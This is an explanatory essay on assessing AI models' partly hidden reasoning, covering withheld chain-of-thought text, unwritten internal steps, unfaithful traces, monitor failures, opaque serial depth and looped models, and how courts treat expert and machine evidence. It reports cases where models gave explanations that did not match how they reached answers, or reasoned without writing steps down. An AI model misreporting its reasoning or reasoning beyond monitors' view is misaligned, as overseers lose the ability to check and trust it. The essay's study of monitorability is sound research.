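# Assessing an AI model's inference when only part of its reasoning is visible

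## How a model's reasoning can be partly out of sight

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train models to do this because it makes them better at tasks that take several steps, such as mathematics, coding and analysis. People can also check the written steps. An engineer who wonders why a model blamed one component for a breakdown can read the steps it wrote before reaching that conclusion.

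A reader may see only part of the reasoning that produced a model's answer. Some of the text may be missing, and some of the model's work may never have been written as text. This matters most when someone else has to rely on the conclusion. For example, when an expert witness bases an opinion on a model's output, the court has to assess an inference it can see only in part. Which evidence would help depends on where the unseen part is, and to understand that, the reader needs to know something about how these models produce text.

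### Tokens, forward passes and the scratchpad

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce one token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which performs a calculation on the output of the layer below. One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and it ends with a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and starts the next forward pass at the bottom of the stack with the longer text.

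A model has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can carry out only so many steps in succession. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares how models get around this limit to jotting down your working on a hard maths problem. The model does part of the problem, writes down the result, and uses that note as input for the next part. The scratchpad is the space for these notes, and the chain of thought is the intermediate text the model writes there before its answer.

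One of the examples in Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for a feature of the company's Claude models, shows what the notes are good for. The question is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the working runs:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The answer is 21. Each line takes its numbers from the line above, so when the model reaches the second line, it can read 147 from the text. Without a scratchpad, it would have to find 147, then find 21, then check that 21 divides 147 before writing the first token of the answer.

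In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, results move from earlier layers to later ones. A forward pass can look up some of the values that previous passes computed, but it cannot feed a late layer's result back into an early layer. As Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, such a result can return to the early layers only as text, so any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to go through the scratchpad at some point. They conclude that on a hard enough task some of the reasoning must appear in writing, though other reasoning that bears on the answer may still be left out. On easier tasks a model may write its steps only because it tends to, which gives less assurance that its reasoning will be visible.

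The programmer Armin Ronacher shows in *What Is Reasoning* (2026) that the scratchpad consists of ordinary text between special marker tokens. When the model emits the opening marker, software routes the text that follows into a stream separate from the final answer. This chain of thought is text the model generates token by token, as it does the answer, rather than a log recorded by an instrument inside the model.

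### What "partly visible" can mean

The visible trace is the part of the chain of thought that a person assessing the inference can read. Hidden reasoning is any processing that contributes to the answer but that the assessor cannot read in the trace. This definition covers three quite different situations.

In the simplest case, the text exists and the provider withholds it. Anthropic's interface for developers has no setting that returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can ask for a summary written by a different model, and on the newer models they get no reasoning text unless they ask. They pay for the full reasoning either way, so the billed token count does not match the text on the screen. (The three lines of division above are such a summary.) OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, documentation from the period of its GPT-5.5 model, describes a similar arrangement. In a sample usage record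 there, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens that the model produced, or 86 percent, were reasoning tokens. Google likewise offers "thought summaries" of its Gemini models' raw output.

A summary can differ from the original reasoning in ways that matter when assessing an inference. Suppose a model writes that a log entry is ambiguous, tries another explanation, and returns to the first without settling the doubt. A summary that reports only the first explanation sounds more certain than the original. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that summaries can lose hedging and backtracking in this way, and can also add coherence that the original lacked. They did not test how often either happens. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas.

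Reasoning can also go unseen because the model never wrote it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, as it named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model answered Austin without writing the intermediate step, that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers found internal activity that represented this step. When they replaced the concept of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento, so the model had taken the unwritten step and its answer depended on it.

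Newer models can link more than two facts without writing out the steps. In a test posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, Subramani asked for a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as a certain grain. The question identified the grain only as the one used in a country's national drink, and the country only by its flag, a red disc on a white field. The instructions forbade any working, and OpenAI's interface showed zero reasoning tokens. GPT-6 Astra gave the right name in all 20 attempts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in one of 20. OpenAI reportedly built Astra as a looped model, which can run the text through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token. Subramani describes the test as informal and allows that Astra might reach some such answers by a short cut that skips links in the chain. Even so, a full transcript of Astra's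 20 runs would contain only a surname. The same kind of unwritten computation also goes on in every forward pass while a model is filling its scratchpad.

The remaining situation is harder to notice because the trace looks complete. Each step seems to follow from the last, but something the text never gives as a reason influenced the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, sort patients into ten thyroid conditions using 22 details, including age, sex, medication and laboratory values. They then deleted the sentence that gave the patient's sex and ran the same cases again, in batches of 1,000 chains of thought. Comparing the results gives a minimum for how much that detail influenced the answers. If a model reaches the right diagnosis in 50 percent of runs with the sentence and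 in 40 percent without it, then the sentence influenced at least (50 − 40) / 50, or a fifth, of the right answers in the original runs.

In the cases where the deletion made a clear difference, that minimum averaged 19 percent. The patient's sex almost never appeared as a reason in the written reasoning. Models often copy out all of a patient's details before they begin, so Bürger and colleagues counted only traces in which the model used the detail. The model needed its written steps in these cases, since it had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the right diagnosis when it had to answer at once, but those steps left out one of the things that shaped the result. The method gives a rate over many runs and cannot establish whether the patient's sex influenced any particular run.

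A provider that has kept a withheld text can hand it over to a court or to an expert under terms of confidentiality. But no document contains the Texas step or the influence of the patient's sex, so evidence about those has to come from measurements inside the model or from experiments on it.

### Faithful, monitorable, readable, reliable

Even a reader with the entire chain of thought would have several separate things to establish about it.

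Readability is the most superficial measure of a reasoning trace. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose rating it from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), regardless of whether the reasoning is correct. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also scores coverage, or whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the answer. A trace can score well on both even if its argument is poor or its last line contradicts the answer.

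Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer. Li and colleagues count a single step as faithful only if the model's internal activity carries the content of the step and that activity contributes causally to the output. Davies and Bearman list three ways written reasoning can be unfaithful. A model may reach an answer first and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra forward passes it gets by writing more text, even though the text does not reflect the computation done in those passes. Or it may encode information in its wording that an ordinary reader would miss.

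Monitorability is how well a reader, whether a person or another model, can detect a given property of the model's behaviour from its trace, its actions or other signals. It depends on the reader and the property. Reliability here means how often the model's conclusions are right in cases of a given kind, which one can measure without reading any trace.

A model can give a clear, sensible explanation of its reasoning that does not match how it reached its answer. This is easy to miss because we normally trust such explanations from people. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for 36 + 59, it correctly answered 95. Inside the model, one line of computation estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two then combined. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method children learn at school, in which they carry the 1. That method is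 arithmetically sound, but it was not the one Claude had used.

A faithful trace can also contain a mistake that makes the answer wrong. Suppose a model has to convert a pressure of 12 bar into pounds per square inch. It writes that one bar is 15.4 psi (the true figure is about 14.5), multiplies, and answers 184.8 instead of roughly 174. If the model did use the factor it wrote, the trace is faithful despite the error, and anyone who knows the conversion can use the trace to find the error in seconds.

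Some errors are harder to find. Li and colleagues describe a model that reviewed some program code and reported a security hole, claiming that stray null characters would make the program underestimate the length of a text and reserve too little memory for it. The argument is fluent but wrong. The function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the measurement cannot fall short in that way. A jury of three OpenAI models had the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer, and it unanimously accepted the analysis. Two human reviewers rejected it. Across the three models in the study, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that stronger monitors may well do better, but whether a reader catches a bad argument is a separate question from whether the argument is faithful.

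A monitor can also succeed without showing anything about faithfulness. In another experiment by the same group, a monitor had to tell which answers a model had changed after a prompt claimed that an expert favoured a wrong option. It judged all 22 cases correctly, but so did a simple rule that used only the final answer.

### The plant fire

In this invented case, a fire damages a chemical plant, and the owner sues the firm that maintained the plant's valves. The owner's expert witness, an engineer, gives a reasoning model the maintenance logs and asks for the most likely cause. The model answers that a shut-off valve failed to close fully and let flammable vapour escape.

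The visible trace mentions a note that the valve was slow to close, a repair that the firm postponed, and a drop in pressure on the night of the fire. It then concludes that the valve was at fault. The logs also contain entries about an overheating pump nearby. The trace lists these once and does not discuss them. No entry records the valve's position when the fire began.

The model's provider reported that 35 percent of token-level reasoning in the run lay outside the visible chain of thought, but did not explain what this meant. The defence argues that a court cannot accept an inference when a third of it is missing. The engineer replies that the other two thirds make good sense.

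Both are reading a lot into the number. If the 35 percent is text that the provider withheld, it may include a discussion of the pump that gives good grounds for ruling it out or raises a doubt that the visible trace omits, and someone could check. If it stands for computation inside forward passes, the model may have moved from "slow to close" to "failed to close" there, and no text of that step exists to request. The engineer's question may also have hinted at the valve and biased the answer toward it, in which case the trace could read just as it does now, whatever the percentage. What may the court conclude from the 35 percent figure about the inference that a valve fault caused the fire?

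## What courts require of an expert's or a machine's inference

No American rule of evidence sets the share of an inference that a court must be able to see. A judge in the plant-fire case would therefore ask whether the owner, who wants to use the engineer's opinion, has shown that it is reliable, rather than whether 65 percent is enough. The model's written reasoning would matter as far as it helps to show that the opinion is reliable.

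Lawyers distinguish the admissibility of evidence from its weight. The judge decides admissibility, which is whether the jury may hear the evidence at all. The jury, or the judge in a trial without a jury, then decides weight, which is how far the evidence should persuade. Gaps in a model's reasoning might make an opinion inadmissible, or they might affect only its weight by giving the other side good questions for cross-examination.

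### Rule 702, element by element

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in federal courts, and many states have a similar rule. A witness must qualify as an expert through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party offering the testimony, known as the proponent, must then persuade the judge that the testimony meets four more requirements.

Under paragraph (a), the witness's specialised knowledge must help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact. A witness who only reads out a model's answer has trouble meeting this requirement, because the knowledge is not the witness's own. A similar problem arose in *Dura Automotive Systems v. CTS* (2002), where a hydrologist relied on computer models of groundwater flow that colleagues had run, but was not an expert in that kind of modelling. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld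 the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony. The court explained that experts may use assistants but may not act as the mouthpiece of a specialist in another field.

Paragraph (b) requires sufficient facts or data. If an expert used a model, these include whatever was in the prompt, so an expert who did not keep the prompt may fail this requirement before the court considers the model's reasoning.

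Paragraph (c) requires reliable principles and methods, and paragraph (d) requires that the opinion reflect a reliable application of them to the facts of the case. A laboratory that runs a sound blood test on the wrong person's sample satisfies (c) and fails (d).

The proponent must show that each requirement is more likely than not satisfied, but need not show the same of the expert's conclusion. Two experts who contradict each other can therefore both meet the requirements. A judge who finds a method slightly more likely than not to be reliable must treat (c) as satisfied, even if the judge doubts the expert's conclusion.

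The Supreme Court had applied this standard to questions of admissibility since 1987, but the text of Rule 702 did not mention it until December 2023. Furman (2026) recalls in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts treated the rule's requirements as questions of weight for the jury. (Judge Jesse Furman chairs that committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules.) The 2023 amendment wrote the standard into the rule. It also changed the test in paragraph (d) from whether the expert had applied the method reliably to whether the opinion itself reflects a reliable application. A court can therefore exclude an opinion that claims more than the expert's method supports, even if the method is sound. The committee had in mind forensic examiners who claim absolute certainty for a comparison they made by eye.

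Many objections still go to the weight of the evidence rather than its admissibility. For example, once a judge finds that an expert had a sufficient basis for an opinion, the jury decides how much it matters that the expert skipped some of the published studies.

### How judges decide whether a method is reliable

The main guidance on reliability comes from three Supreme Court cases of the 1990s. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that an anti-nausea drug taken in pregnancy had caused birth defects. The Court told trial judges to examine an expert's method and listed factors to consider: whether the technique can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its operation, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. The list is a guide, and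 a method can pass without satisfying every item.

No item on the list requires a judge to follow the steps from input to output. An unexplained technique could in principle do well on every item if enough people had tested it and published the results.

*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) is stricter about unexplained conclusions. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed PCBs, toxic chemicals in the fluid of the transformers he repaired. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. Joiner was an adult with much smaller exposure and a different type of cancer. The experts also cited four studies of people. In one, the researchers had declined to blame PCBs for the deaths they found, and another did not mention PCBs.

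In *Joiner*, the Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the expert testimony. A judge does not have to admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so, and may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". Lawyers often call such say-so *ipse dixit*, Latin for "he himself said it". The Court also told appeals courts to overturn these rulings only for an abuse of discretion, so two judges could treat similar gaps differently and both be upheld.

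The "analytical gap" in *Joiner* was a lack of support for the conclusion, not a missing step in the reasoning. The experts had explained how they got from the mouse studies to the patient, but those studies did not support their conclusion. A model's trace could be complete and fully visible and still have this kind of gap.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on technical skill or experience rather than science. After a tyre blew out on a minivan and a passenger died, a tyre analyst inspected the tyre by sight and touch and blamed a defect. The analyst's rule was to blame a defect unless the tyre showed at least two of four physical signs that the owner had run it underinflated or overloaded. The Court upheld the exclusion of this testimony because there was no sign that other experts used the rule, and because the tyre was old, worn and badly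 patched, which made the analyst's confidence hard to justify. It did not object to inspection by sight and touch in general. The justices held that an expert in court must show the same intellectual rigour as an expert in the field.

### The older test of general acceptance

Some states, including New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington, still use the general acceptance test from *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted to introduce the result of an early lie detector that measured blood pressure. The court refused because the technique had not gained general acceptance in its field. *Daubert* replaced this test in federal courts but kept general acceptance as one consideration among several.

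Under *Frye*, a judge asks what the relevant specialists think of a novel method and does not have to assess its reliability independently. For a language model, the result depends largely on how the judge describes the method. Engineers may widely accept using a model to search maintenance records, but few would accept its conclusion about why a valve failed.

A Washington trial judge applied the test to AI in *State v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case in which the defence offered a phone video sharpened with AI software. The judge excluded the enhanced version because forensic video analysts had not accepted the technique and because the software used "opaque methods" to determine what the picture should show. The original video remained available, so the jury lost little evidence.

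### Three rulings on experts who used chatbots

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a family trust in Saratoga County, New York, an expert calculated how much the trust had lost because the trustee kept a property in the Bahamas. The expert had used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to cross-check the figures. When testifying, the expert could not remember the prompt, name Copilot's sources, or explain how Copilot worked.

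The judge then tried Copilot on three court computers, asking how much $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. They differed by only about a third of one percent, but the judge thought any variation in such a calculation cast doubt on the tool. The court rejected the damages calculation, which had other faults too. It also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it and that such evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing. This is a trial court's decision, so other courts do not have to follow it.

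*Kohls v. Ellison* (2025) concerned a Minnesota law against deepfakes in elections. The state submitted a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. Hancock had used GPT-4o to help draft the declaration, which cited two academic articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock stood by the substance of the opinion, but the federal judge excluded the declaration and refused to accept a corrected one because the false citations had destroyed Hancock's credibility with the court. The judge did not object to experts using AI for research, but faulted Hancock for failing to check what it produced.

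In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), an expert gave an opinion on how the maker of a hand tool had fixed its head to the handle. After writing the report, the expert asked ChatGPT for the best way to do this and was "quite amazed" that its answer matched the opinion. A federal judge in New York refused to exclude the testimony. The expert had decades of experience with joining different materials, had reached the opinion without ChatGPT, and had not used it to supply false authorities.

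Nobody in these three cases had to decide whether a model's reasoning was sound. In *Ferlito*, the expert's opinion would have had the same basis without ChatGPT's answer. In *Weber*, a full transcript of Copilot's reasoning would have helped, but so would a saved prompt and a spreadsheet.

### Machine output with no expert behind it

Rule 702 regulates witnesses, so when an expert relies on a model, the judge can examine that reliance along with the rest of the opinion. The law is less clear when a party offers the model's output on its own, or through someone who ran the system but knows nothing about it. The rules require the party to authenticate the output by showing that it is what the party says it is, but the standard is low, and a written certificate can be enough.

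To close this gap, the evidence committee proposed a new Rule 707 on "machine-generated evidence". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reprints the version released for public comment in August 2025. Under that version, if a party offered such evidence without an expert, and Rule 702 would cover the same content coming from a witness, the judge could admit it only if it met Rule 702's requirements (a) to (d). The proposed rule exempted "simple scientific instruments".

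The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out that the phrase, taken literally, covers a computer printout. *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), from a former chair of the Florida Bar's business law section, argues that the comparison with expert witnesses fails because AI output is neither testimony nor human opinion.

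Commentators also disagreed about whether there was a problem to solve. In testimony for a January hearing, published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reported searching the case law and finding no attempt to offer a generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both may be right, since facial recognition and similar tools are not generative AI.

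For a partly visible inference, the most important disagreement was over whether courts should ever admit AI output without an expert to explain it. Some commentators wanted an expert every time, while others thought unbiased validation tests could establish reliability without one. Judge Richard Sullivan, a committee member, had addressed the problem at a 2024 meeting covered in Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*. He said that if no witness can explain how a machine learns, "This doesn't mean it's not reliable", but the usual *Daubert* analysis will not work on it.

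The committee redrafted the rule in the spring of 2026. The new version covers a "product of artificial intelligence" and keeps the four requirements. The proponent would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but the judge could accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances." The proponent would also have to notify the other side in time for it to prepare a response.

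A draft note to judges accompanies the text and addresses unexplained results. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. The proponent can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by proving, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors. Under the note, judges should also consider whether those studies resemble the case at hand, what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. These last points would matter a great deal for a commercial reasoning model, because its provider may withhold the reasoning text and later withdraw the model itself.

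None of this is law. Furman reports that on 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the new draft for comment and to consult technology experts first. In June its parent body, the Standing Committee, sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The judiciary's next request for comments on rule changes, U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (August 2026), included Evidence Rules 104 and 902 but not 707.

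The committee planned an October symposium on whether it needed the rule at all. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* urged it to look beyond admissibility and ask whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. The committee met in Boston on 15 October, and Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) describes a panel there on deepfakes, the subject of a separate draft rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that Rule 707 could not take effect before mid-2029, even if the committee revives it.

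Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead close the gap by treating AI statements as hearsay, according to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Hearsay rules generally stop a witness from repeating another person's out-of-court statement as proof that it is true. Under Bellin's proposal, a police officer could not simply testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit, though courts would still admit some AI statements, as they do some human hearsay. The committee had doubted that hearsay law could help, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a machine. The proposal would not affect an expert who relies on a model, since the rules already require the expert to show that the tool is reliable.

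### Secret scores and unexplained opinions

Courts have sometimes accepted a result without seeing how a program produced it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering a score from a program called COMPAS, which rated him a high risk for reoffending. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret and would not reveal how it weighed the factors. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process.

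The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, because Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required any report that contains a score to warn the judge that the method is secret and that studies have questioned whether it treats minority offenders fairly. *Loomis* shows a court restricting the use of an opaque inference, but it is weak support for admitting secret methods at trial, because the ordinary rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

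British judges are stricter with experts who do not explain their reasoning. In *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), a home carer in Glasgow had slipped on an icy path and sued her employer. The UK Supreme Court allowed a health and safety expert to give evidence about the risks and about attachments that improve a shoe's grip on ice. It said that such evidence needs, among other things, a reliable body of knowledge or experience behind it. An earlier Scottish case had said that an expert's bare assertion normally carries little weight. Lord Reed and Lord Hodge thought this too generous and called such evidence "worthless". Their objection to experts who give no reasons would apply equally to an expert whose only reason is a model's output.

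European Union law goes furthest towards requiring an account of what a machine did, though for people affected by automated decisions rather than for courts weighing evidence. In case C-203/22 (2025), a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, so a plausible account of how credit scoring usually works would not be enough.

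A copy of the algorithm would not be enough either, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. Bürger and colleagues did something similar when they deleted a patient's sex and ran the cases again. This requires no access to the model's written steps. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

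### Whether the law demands visible reasoning

A lawyer trying to keep a partly hidden inference out of an American court could cite *Joiner*, in which the Supreme Court refused to accept an expert's say-so. Federal rules also require most hired experts to write a report giving the "basis and reasons" for their opinions. A committee note from 2000 calls for experts who rely on experience to explain how that experience leads to their conclusion.

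These requirements apply to the witness's reasons. Whether they also apply to the model's reasons depends on how much the opinion relies on the model. Suppose a metallurgist asks a model why a steel bolt snapped, and it suggests that hydrogen had made the metal brittle. The metallurgist then examines the broken surface under an electron microscope, finds cracks running between the grains, as expected, and rules out the other likely causes. The opinion now rests on the examination, so it doesn't matter how the model reached its suggestion. If the metallurgist instead adopts the suggestion without examining the bolt, the opinion relies on the model, and the proponent has to show that the model can be trusted with this kind of question.

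Even then, the law does not require every step to be visible. *Kumho Tire* mentions a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff. No such person can write out how they do it. The Court suggested that a judge might ask whether others in the field would accept the tester's preparation, and one could also test them with unlabelled bottles. For machines, the draft note to Rule 707 similarly allows validation studies to make up for a missing explanation. These rules require proof of reliability, and an explanation is the usual way to provide it.

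A low error rate on tests is good evidence under Rule 702(c) that the method works. It is weaker evidence under Rule 702(d), because the case in court may differ from the test cases in an important way, or the expert may have left an important document out of the prompt. A visible trace can help here. If it shows that the model used a pressure reading from the wrong day, the other side can find the mistake and show it to the jury, however well the model does on average.

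But none of these rules tests whether a readable trace shows how the model reached its answer, so a judge who takes the trace as proof of that is making an assumption. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would have been clear to any court, but Claude had done the sum another way. A human expert can also give reasons that were not the real ones, and courts traditionally use cross-examination to find out. Questioning a model the same way may only produce more text of the same kind, so an opponent who doubts the trace would do better to change the inputs and run the model again.

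## What a model can work out without writing it down

The defence in the plant-fire case could argue that the model had settled on the valve before it wrote any reasoning. Whether that is plausible depends on how much the model can work out without writing. Some researchers try to estimate this from a model's design, by calculating the longest chain of dependent steps it could carry out between one piece of readable text and the next. Others forbid a model to write any working and test which tasks it still gets right.

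### The longest chain between two tokens

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, call the length of this chain a model's opaque serial depth. They measure it by breaking the model's computation into elementary operations that take at most two numbers each, such as addition or multiplication. Operations that do not depend on each other can happen at the same time and count as one step. Adding eight numbers therefore takes three steps rather than seven. The first step adds the numbers in four pairs, the second adds the four results in two pairs, and the third adds the last two. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, so 8,192 numbers take 13.

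The next task is to mark every point where readable text appears and find the longest path from one marked point to the next. In an ordinary transformer every token is such a point, so the path cannot be longer than one forward pass. The definition strictly refers to the shallowest arrangement of operations that gives the same outputs, excluding absurdly large ones such as a table of every possible answer. Finding that arrangement is impractical, so researchers count the steps in one that works, which gives an upper limit on the depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted 4,490 steps for the smallest of four Gemma 3 models from Google and 11,662 for the largest.

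These steps are arithmetic operations, and a model may need a great many of them just to recall that Dallas is in Texas. A forward pass with low depth can still do a lot of computation, because it performs an enormous number of operations in parallel. The depth limit matters when each step needs the result of the previous one. If widely believed conjectures in the theory of computation are true, shallow circuits cannot solve some problems, including a standard form of planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a model of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within one pass.

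Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, proposes a more specific version, which mainly adds a rule for which tokens count as readable. The model must have learned to produce these tokens by imitating human text or other media that people understand. Its developers must not have added invented symbols to the vocabulary, or trained the model to use words as a code for its internal state. Ordinary later training does not disqualify a token, even if it garbles the chain of thought, so people may be unable to follow the trace even when the depth is low.

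Redwood also lets each elementary operation do more, which lowers the count. Under its rules, the smallest Gemma 3 model has a depth of at most 1,954, less than half the original figure. An expert who quoted a depth in court would therefore have to state the counting rules too. When a model's design is secret, Redwood recommends stating its depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both counted by the same rules.

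For a standard transformer, Redwood's approximation is:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ sequence length⌉ + 17)

The hidden size is how many numbers the model uses internally to represent each token, the sequence length is the number of tokens in the text, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because most of the depth comes from large sums.

In a model with 100 layers and a hidden size of 8,192, reading a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, since 8,192 is 2¹³ and 131,072 is 2¹⁷. The whole pass therefore has a depth of 8,600 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds one step per layer, or 100 in all. Some experimental designs feed the model's internal state straight back to the first layer instead of turning it into text. After 1,000 such rounds, the depth would be 8.6 million steps.

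The count can be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, has an unusually high depth largely because each layer repeats a small balancing calculation on 16 numbers. Redwood considers this a flaw in its own measure, because the calculation uses nothing the model has learned and could hardly contain any reasoning.

### Models that run their layers more than once

Redwood estimates that, on past trends, the depth of ordinary models would double only every three to four years. A looped model can double its depth immediately by reusing its layers.

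Raschka, who writes about model design, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model with 22 layers. The output of the last layer goes back to layer 1 and passes through all 22 again. The model does the work of 44 layers but stores the learned numbers for only 22, which saves memory. Running the whole stack k times multiplies the depth by k, so two passes would take the 100-layer model above from a depth of 8,600 to about 17,200. Among open models with a written chain of thought, Redwood found none with a depth above 17,000. Looping doesn't necessarily make a model unusually deep, though, since 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 ordinary ones.

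Multiplying by k assumes that each loop stores its own values for later tokens to look up. Nanbeige stores the values from its two passes separately, so a new token's first pass can look up only the values stored during earlier tokens' first passes.

Suppose instead that a model runs ten loops but has room for only five sets of values, so that loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored. When the model processes the next token, loop 1 reads the previous token's result from loop 6. A late result has then reached an early stage without becoming text. This can repeat at each later token, so the chain can grow for as long as the model keeps writing, whatever it writes. In such a design, ten loops per token would no longer limit the depth. Developers may not want this, though. When Nanbeige's team tried sharing stored values between the two passes, the model performed worse.

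This objection matters for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI reportedly built with loops. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". It is unclear from this statement how the loops share memory, or whether the figure covers one token or a whole run. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak has denied that the company has trained a fully recurrent model. Outsiders cannot check either statement without access to the design.

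### How long a task can the model do in its head?

Capability tests don't require knowing the model's design. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff report a project that gave 14 models questions from 43 benchmarks and stopped them from writing any reasoning before they answered. ("No-CoT" means "no chain of thought".) The subjects included mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

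For each question the researchers estimated how long a person would need with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some of these times came from human trials and others from a language model's estimates. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, with success rate on one axis and the logarithm of human time on the other. The no-CoT time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 percent. In symbols, the fitted success rate on a task that takes a person a time t is

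1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

where h is the horizon and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the rate is one half.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from under a minute to about an hour. The horizon had doubled roughly once a year across all the models since 2019, and Ward and colleagues projected that it would reach about 7 minutes by 2028.

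Astra departed from that projection within months. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, researchers from the same project tested it on 37 of the benchmarks and found that it scored at least 98 percent on ten of them. This makes the horizon hard to estimate, because fitting the curve requires tasks that the model fails because they are long, and the suite has too few. Many of the questions Astra fails are short puzzles, so its success rate falls only slightly as human time increases. When the curve is this flat, small changes in the data can greatly shift the point where it crosses 50 percent. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but when the researchers resampled the data, the upper end of the interval was far longer than any task in the suite.

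They therefore added ten hypothetical benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The estimate dropped to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour. When a reader asked what evidence supported the zeros, the researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles, so it would surely fail at very long ones.

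That is a sensible guess, but the answer depends on how many imaginary benchmarks the researchers add. Adding one benchmark of 32-hour tasks gives a middle estimate of 1.6 hours, while adding twenty, starting at one hour, gives 13 minutes. Adding none and leaving out the benchmarks that Astra has nearly mastered gives about 9 minutes. The researchers' best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. They also gave Astra a different instruction from earlier models, which helped it answer immediately, but they doubt that this affects the comparison.

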